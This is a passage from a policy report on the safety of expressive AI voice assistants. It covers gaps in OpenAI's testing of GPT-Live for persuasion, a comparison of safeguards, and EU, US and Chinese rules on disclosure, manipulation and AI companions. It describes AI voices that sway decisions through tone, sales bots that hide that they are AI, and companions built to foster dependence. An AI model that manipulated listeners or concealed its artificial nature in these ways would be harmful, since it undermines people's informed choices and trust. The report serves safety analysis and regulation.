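None of GPT-Live's published safety scores measures the tone of its voice or how much it changes people's minds. OpenAI could also measure persuasion in its side-by-side comparisons with Advanced Voice Mode. Participants would discuss a policy with one of the two models, chosen at random, and give their opinion before and after, so that OpenAI could see whether the more natural voice changed opinions more. Detecting a small effect would take several hundred people per model. Differences in the models' wording could also affect opinions, so OpenAI would have to compare the transcripts too.

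A grader that works from transcripts can't measure the effect of tone, because it would give a reply the same score whether the model read it neutrally or pleadingly. To test for that effect, OpenAI could take replies that had passed its safety checks, have the model read each one both ways, and randomly assign people to hear one version. It could then compare what listeners did next, such as whether they ended the conversation or accepted an offer.

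Before launch, OpenAI ran GPT-Live alongside Advanced Voice Mode on a small share of real conversations. Uberti and Malkani describe this as a test of speed and capacity, in which users heard only the old system. A similar setup could test how a new model would answer real speech, with its hesitations and background noise, before any user hears the model. It could test only the model's next reply, because anything the user said after that would be a response to the old model.

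Other companies can also change the voice after OpenAI has tested it. OpenAI's developer page, *GPT-Live 1*, advertises "natural, expressive voice conversations". Businesses can write instructions about the voice's tone and pace, choose from a wider range of voices, use the assistant on phone calls and ask OpenAI for a custom voice. ChatGPT's safety scores would provide little evidence about the safety of a stern voice requested by a debt collector or a flirtatious one requested by a dating app.

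The businesses can also replace the model behind the voice. In ChatGPT, a separate OpenAI model with its own safety training handles harder questions. Outside developers can instead connect GPT-Live to another company's model. The safety of the answers to harder questions then depends on a system that OpenAI's tests of GPT-Live didn't include.

A more natural voice may change how people talk. OpenAI quotes the chief technology officer of Yelp, an early customer, as saying that callers now speak "fuller, more natural sentences" when GPT-Live-1 answers the phone for restaurants. This testimonial comes without figures, but it fits the finding that people say more aloud than they type. An insurer would have much more use for the extra information than a restaurant does.

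### How persuasion left OpenAI's list of severe risks

In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice for persuasion because persuasion was one of four risks in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. The others were cybersecurity, weapons capable of mass harm and the model's ability to act autonomously. If a model reached "high" risk on any of the four, OpenAI would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to "medium".

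OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced that the company would handle persuasion outside the framework. The revised framework fully tracked only three categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI also named five further areas for research, none of which was persuasion. The GPT-Live card therefore assesses the three tracked categories and has no rating for persuasion. OpenAI may have run tests that it didn't publish, but its public evidence on vocal persuasion still comes from GPT-4o.

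OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable and severe, if AI adds something new to it, and if the harm would be either immediate or impossible to put right. OpenAI didn't explain in the announcement which of these conditions persuasion fails to meet. Measurability is an unlikely reason, since OpenAI had already measured persuasion by GPT-4o's voice. The last condition is a more likely one, because people can change their minds back, though that doesn't help someone who has already transferred their savings. The update also aimed to test models more often with automated evaluations, which is difficult for persuasion because measuring whether a voice changes people's minds requires human participants.

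In place of the framework, OpenAI relies on its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse. The political restrictions wouldn't stop a shop's voice assistant from talking customers into a warranty they don't need. The Model Spec could apply to that case, but OpenAI's models would still have to be tested to see whether they follow it.

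Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. That approach is defensible, since a developer can't decide alone how much persuasion is acceptable in advertising or politics. But regulators would still need measurements, and the developer is in the best position to make them before releasing a product.

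OpenAI is now revising the framework again, for a different reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the most serious level of hacking ability. Constantin (2026) connects the revision to that finding in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

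### Which safeguard addresses which kind of influence

The safeguards work in different ways, so a safeguard that is effective against fraud may be useless against attachment.

| Safeguard | Influence it could reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Preset voices and a check on the voice | Trust in someone the voice imitates | The appeal of the preset voices themselves |
| Watermark | Belief that a synthetic recording is genuine | Live calls, and users who know the voice is artificial |
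| Refusal to guess personal traits | Open profiling of a speaker | Unspoken adjustments to how someone sounds |
| Live checks on words | Dangerous advice or instructions | Tone, and effects that build up slowly |
| Training on emotional reliance | Wording that encourages dependence | Attachment to the sound or to constant company |
| Parental controls | A teenager's exposure to the voice | The same conversations in text |
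| Monitoring after launch | Harmful patterns over months, if OpenAI acts on them | Harm that occurs before anyone notices the pattern |

Most of the published safeguards deal with identity or content, not with any extra influence the same words have when spoken in a confident, warm or human-sounding voice. The check on the preset voice shows that software can monitor sound during a conversation, so a similar program could look for pleading or false urgency. It would need to account for context, because an urgent voice can be appropriate for a character in a bedtime story.

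### Plainer voices, reminders and written confirmation

Making voices less expressive would be the most direct way to reduce their influence, but the evidence for it depends on the setting. ChatGPT's engaging voice made no difference to dependence in the four-week trial, but "ums" did make truck drivers more interested in a load. This suggests that an assistant should speak plainly when it is selling something or asking for permission, but can sound friendly when it is helping someone practise Spanish. A business that profits from an expressive sales voice has little reason to make this change voluntarily, so OpenAI would have to limit how far its customers' instructions can alter the voice.

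A plainer voice assistant should also still have good timing. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 reduced interruptions by almost 80% for users of Speak, a language-learning company, compared with earlier turn-taking systems, which gave learners more time to think. A designer could keep that improvement and still remove the assistant's murmurs of agreement.

Spoken reminders are easy to add, since GPT-Live can already play safety messages. The reminder "You're talking to an AI" matters mainly to people who would otherwise think they were talking to a person, as with the loan customers. ChatGPT users might benefit more from a reminder that they have been talking for an hour, but nobody appears to have tested whether this shortens spoken conversations. People may also learn to ignore a message they hear every night.

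The voice that gives the reminder could matter too. If the warm assistant gives it, the reminder may sound like part of the friendship. A different voice would set it apart, and the early experiment offers some support for this, since changing the voice affected people's judgements more than changing the computer did. Developers could test whether the voice matters by randomly assigning users to hear the same reminder in the assistant's voice or a different one.

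Figures are hard to check by ear, but asking for written confirmation before a consequential action would make up for this. Suppose an assistant recommends moving £8,000 into an account that pays 4.1% but charges for withdrawals. Before the transfer, the user's phone could show the amount, the rate and the charge, and require a tap to confirm. This would also let the user catch a misheard number or an instruction that came from the television.

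Safeguards are increasingly needed because voice assistants can now do more than talk. Uberti and Malkani describe a new feature that lets people use ChatGPT Voice to control their computers and direct other AI agents. If people had to confirm every small step, they would soon approve requests without reading them. It makes more sense to ask only about actions that are expensive or hard to undo, and to restrict what the system can do without asking. OpenAI's sample code for developers, for example, connects the voice assistant to a coding agent that never asks for approval but can only read files.

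To get written confirmation, a smart speaker without a screen would have to send the details to a phone, and some of the people who rely most on voice can't read a screen. For them, a slow spoken summary followed by a pause would work better. Confirmation also covers only what people do through the assistant. It would miss someone who is persuaded by a voice to sell their shares and phones their broker, or someone who stops calling their friends, because neither gives the assistant an action to confirm.

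## Laws on disclosure, manipulation and AI companions

OpenAI chose the safeguards on its voice assistant and can change them, as it did when it dropped persuasion from its list of severe risks. A law, by contrast, binds every company that sells in the market it covers. The European Union, the United States and China all have rules that apply to AI systems that talk, and the most common requirement is that companies tell people they are dealing with an AI.

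### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It places some duties on "providers", which develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, and others on "deployers", organisations that use one professionally. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), passed in July, amended the Act to add bans and postpone some older rules.

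| Rule | Applies from | Is speech treated differently from text? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | No |
| Ban on reading emotions at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | Yes, it covers the voice but not writing |
| Duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | No, but a human-sounding voice makes an exemption harder to get |
| Machine-readable marks on synthetic content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | No |
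| Labels on deep fakes | 2 August 2026 | Yes, the rule for text is much narrower |
| Ban on AI systems for sexual deep fakes made without consent | 2 December 2026 | Yes, it names audio but not text |
| High-risk rules for other emotion recognition | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 | Yes, it covers the voice but not writing |

### When a persuasive voice becomes illegal manipulation

The manipulation ban, reproduced in RGPD's *Prohibited AI practices*, applies to techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. The technique must also appreciably weaken people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A company can break the ban by distorting people's behaviour even if it did not intend to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU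 AI Act* notes that the European Commission treats the causal link as a separate condition.

Sound can be one of these techniques. The law firm Freshfields cites the Commission's example of a system that plays background audio to make people anxious, which changes what they do. A warm or confident voice is a harder case because listeners can hear it, so it is not obviously subliminal, and a company could argue that it chose the voice to be pleasant.

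The research on voices suggests that causation would be difficult to prove for any one person. In Van Zant and Berger's experiment, 76% of listeners chose the recommended task after a normal reading and 81% after a persuasive one. If the persuasive reading put nobody off, it changed the choice of about 5 of those 81 people, so the chance that it changed any particular person's choice was

5 ÷ 81 ≈ 6%.

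The truck drivers' interest in a load rose from 35% to about 48% when the bot said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the same calculation gives about 27% for them. No court could pick out the affected people from either group. But a regulator could still show that the voice changed decisions across all the customers who heard it, if the company had tested two voices on random groups and kept the results. The amending law lets the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, order companies to preserve data and explain their systems.

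The other obstacle to applying the ban is showing harm. The listeners lost nothing by doing one task instead of another, and the drivers were looking for work. The ban would fit a case where an assistant's pleading tone led pensioners to move their savings into a ruinous investment. It fits gradual attachment poorly, because someone who talks to a companion slightly longer each night never makes a single harmful decision that a lawyer could point to.

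### Telling people that the voice is artificial

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this duty to voice assistants, avatars, humanoid robots, companion apps and robotic pets. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

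The notice must come no later than the first interaction. For a voice assistant or phone call, the Commission suggests a spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". The notice cannot consist only of a distinctive tone, a line in the terms and conditions, a watermark that only software can detect, or a vague word such as "assistant". The system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems likely to be confused.

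One notice is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders where people may become emotionally attached, as with companions; where a misunderstanding could cause harm, as with financial or health advice; and where the users are children or otherwise vulnerable. It also warns that people stop noticing messages they see too often.

Providers can skip the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with a machine. That is easier to argue if the machine has visible mechanical parts, and harder if it has a human-sounding voice or a human profile picture. The Commission wants the exemption used only when there is almost no doubt, and rules it out for systems open to a general public that includes children or others who may find it less obvious. The provider of a coding assistant sold only to professional programmers can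 rely on the exemption, but OpenAI probably can't for ChatGPT, even though people who open it already know that its voice is artificial.

These rules would have changed some of the field experiments. A company in the EU can no longer wait until late in a sales call to disclose that the caller is an AI, as Luo and colleagues' loan bot did with some customers. The Act exempts systems used only for scientific research, and the Commission gives as an example a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation. A bot that sells real loans has another purpose, so researchers would probably have to drop the undisclosed half of the experiment. The freight platform's bot introduced itself as an AI but called itself "the dispatcher" seconds later, which is the kind of ambiguity the Commission warns against.

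The same duty covers AI agents that act for someone, for example by phoning a restaurant to book a table. They should disclose that they are artificial and whom they represent.

### Marks, labels and cloned voices

Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on synthetic audio, video, images and text, and offer a way to detect it. Since 2 December 2026 this has applied to older systems too. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission has accepted a code of practice as an adequate way for companies to show that they comply.

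Live speech may be exempt from the marking rule. The Commission allows an exception for content that is consumed immediately and not recorded, if marking isn't technically feasible and the audience knows the content is artificial. Its examples are video games and virtual reality, but a conversation with a voice assistant could be similar. Feasibility doesn't depend on a particular company's resources, so a competitor would struggle to argue that marking live speech isn't feasible when OpenAI already watermarks supported audio from GPT-Live.

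Deployers have to label deep fakes, which the Act defines as realistic AI-made images, audio or video that would falsely appear authentic. The Commission reads this definition broadly enough to include imitations of people who don't exist but plausibly could, so an invented newsreader with a realistic voice can be a deep fake. A consultant who commissioned a call like the one that imitated President Biden would have to label it. The equivalent duty for text covers only publications meant to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it doesn't apply if a human reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility.

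Private individuals don't have to label deep fakes they make for purely personal reasons, even if they post them on social media, but the provider of the software must still mark the file. A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice will ignore both duties, and her mother won't run detection software during a frightening phone call.

### Emotion recognition

The Act's strictest rules on voice apply to systems that use it to infer how someone feels. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, except for medical or safety reasons. *Prohibited practices*, a list of examples from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes call centres that track their employees' anger by voice. This rule does not prohibit employers from inferring the same anger from an employee's emails, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited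 AI practices part II*.

Customers have less protection than staff. As Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains, the ban on workplace emotion recognition does not cover a call centre that monitors its callers' emotions. The call centre must tell callers about the system, but the stricter rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. So a company may listen for hesitation in a customer's voice and adjust its sales pitch, as long as it discloses the monitoring and doesn't break the manipulation ban.

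It is unclear how these rules apply to the newest voice models. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer emotions or intentions. A model that processes sound directly may respond to a shaky voice even if nobody built it to detect distress. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which picks up frustration from tone and speed, seems closer to the definition. If a school used such a model as a tutor, the feature that lets it recognise confusion from a pupil's voice and slow down might be illegal, while a typed tutor could legally respond to "I don't get it".

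### The United States

American law has no general equivalent of the AI Act, but a federal law, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024, weeks after the New Hampshire robocall, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that this includes AI-generated voices. With some exceptions, companies therefore need a person's consent before calling them with a synthetic voice, and must state who is responsible for the call.

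The ruling requires callers to get consent but not to disclose that the voice is an AI, although the FCC proposed such a duty in August 2024. It covers only calls that a company makes, so a restaurant can have an AI answer its phone. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the 1991 law, though it would be hard to argue that a synthetic voice isn't artificial.

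New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, and California's, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025 and invited comments for a month. The table gives the terms of that draft.

| | California | New York | China (2025 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Systems that simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and discussing personal matters | Services that imitate a human personality and engage people emotionally |
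| Disclosure | When a reasonable person would think the chatbot was human, and always to users known to be minors | At the start, but no more than once a day | Prominent notice to all users |
| Reminders | Every three hours, for users known to be minors | Every three hours, for everyone | After two hours of continuous use |
| Suicide and self-harm | A published protocol, with referral to crisis services | A protocol, with referral to crisis services | A human takes over the conversation |
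| Speech | Exempts simple smart speakers | Notice may be spoken or written | Covers text, images, audio and video alike |

California's law exempts a stand-alone speaker that takes voice commands, as long as it doesn't sustain a relationship with the user or produce replies likely to cause an emotional response. An older speaker that sets timers would qualify, but one that runs an expressive language model and remembers its owner's troubles probably would not. The exemption depends on how the device behaves, so having a voice doesn't determine whether the law covers a product.

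In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. As introduced, it would ban companion chatbots for minors and make chatbots tell users every 30 minutes that they are not human.

### China's limits on design

The Chinese draft goes further than the American laws because it also regulates companies' design goals. Providers could not design services to replace users' social contact, control their psychology or make them addicted. Services would have to let users leave when they asked, and could not imitate an elderly user's relatives. Children would need a guardian's consent for emotional companionship.

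A ban on trying to create dependence addresses the gradual harm that the EU's manipulation ban handles badly, but it may be just as hard to enforce. A company that gives its companion a warmer voice can say that users prefer that voice. An inspector would need internal documents or experiments to show that the company chose it because it kept people talking.

Separate Chinese labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require some synthetic audio to include a spoken notice or a rhythmic sound. The European Commission does not accept a tone alone when an AI is talking to someone, which is sensible because a tone informs only people who know what it means.

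### What disclosure can achieve

The European Commission gives two kinds of reason for disclosure. It expects people who know they are dealing with an AI to rely on it less and adjust their trust. It also appeals to autonomy and human dignity, which would matter even if disclosure did not change how people behave.

The prediction holds best where people would otherwise think they were talking to a person. Disclosure cut loan sales sharply, but it had no detectable effect on the truck drivers' interest in a load or on trust in Schanke and colleagues' game. Social-response theory would explain the two null results, because it doesn't require people to mistake the machine for a person. Disclosure can correct a false belief about who is speaking, but it doesn't change the voice's warmth, confidence or timing.

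Most users of a companion app already know that it isn't human, and the reminders may rarely reach them. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour every night spends about 30 hours a month with it but never triggers a three-hour reminder. In New York, the app would still have to tell them each evening that it isn't human. A rule based on total weekly use would cover this person, although nobody has shown that a reminder would change their habit.

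Telling people what an AI is trying to do may work better than telling them only that it is an AI. Such a warning reduced a chatbot's influence in typed conversations. A customer who hears "I'm an AI, and the shop pays me to sell you this warranty" has more reason to be careful than one who hears only "I'm an AI." But Van Zant and Berger found that a persuasive tone still worked on listeners who knew that the manufacturer had paid for the review, so the warning may not cancel the effect of a voice.

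The case for telling people they are talking to a machine holds whatever these results show. Suppose a widow gets a call about her late husband's insurance and spends ten minutes telling a kind voice about him, unaware that it is a machine. Even if she would have bought the same policy had she known, she has confided in someone who doesn't exist, and she might have wanted to save that conversation for a person. People also give callers patience, sympathy and promises. Borrowers kept fewer of the promises they made to a debt-collecting AI than of those they made to a human, which suggests that many people think they owe a machine less. A company that hides its use of a machine gets the treatment people would give a human, without having earned it.

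People are entitled to refuse to deal with a machine for reasons a company considers foolish, just as they can refuse to buy from a rude shop assistant with the best prices in town. If the loan was a good one, disclosure led many people to turn it down, perhaps because of a prejudice against machines. But if that justified not telling them they were dealing with a machine, a salesman could also lie about anything that customers weigh too heavily.

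Disclosure also needs to be required by law more than most other safeguards do, because a company that discloses voluntarily may lose sales to a competitor that doesn't. The loan experiment suggests that the loss can be large. If every company has to disclose, none gains by staying silent. The disclosure itself is a small burden, since "This is an AI-powered assistant" takes about two seconds to say.

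Disclosure would do harm if companies or courts treated it as permission to manipulate users. A flirtatious companion could tell a lonely person every evening that it is an AI and still be designed to keep them talking until morning. The AI Act guards against this in principle, because a system that meets its disclosure duty must still comply with the Act's other rules. The manipulation ban comes closest to covering such a companion, but it applies only if a regulator can prove that the companion caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.
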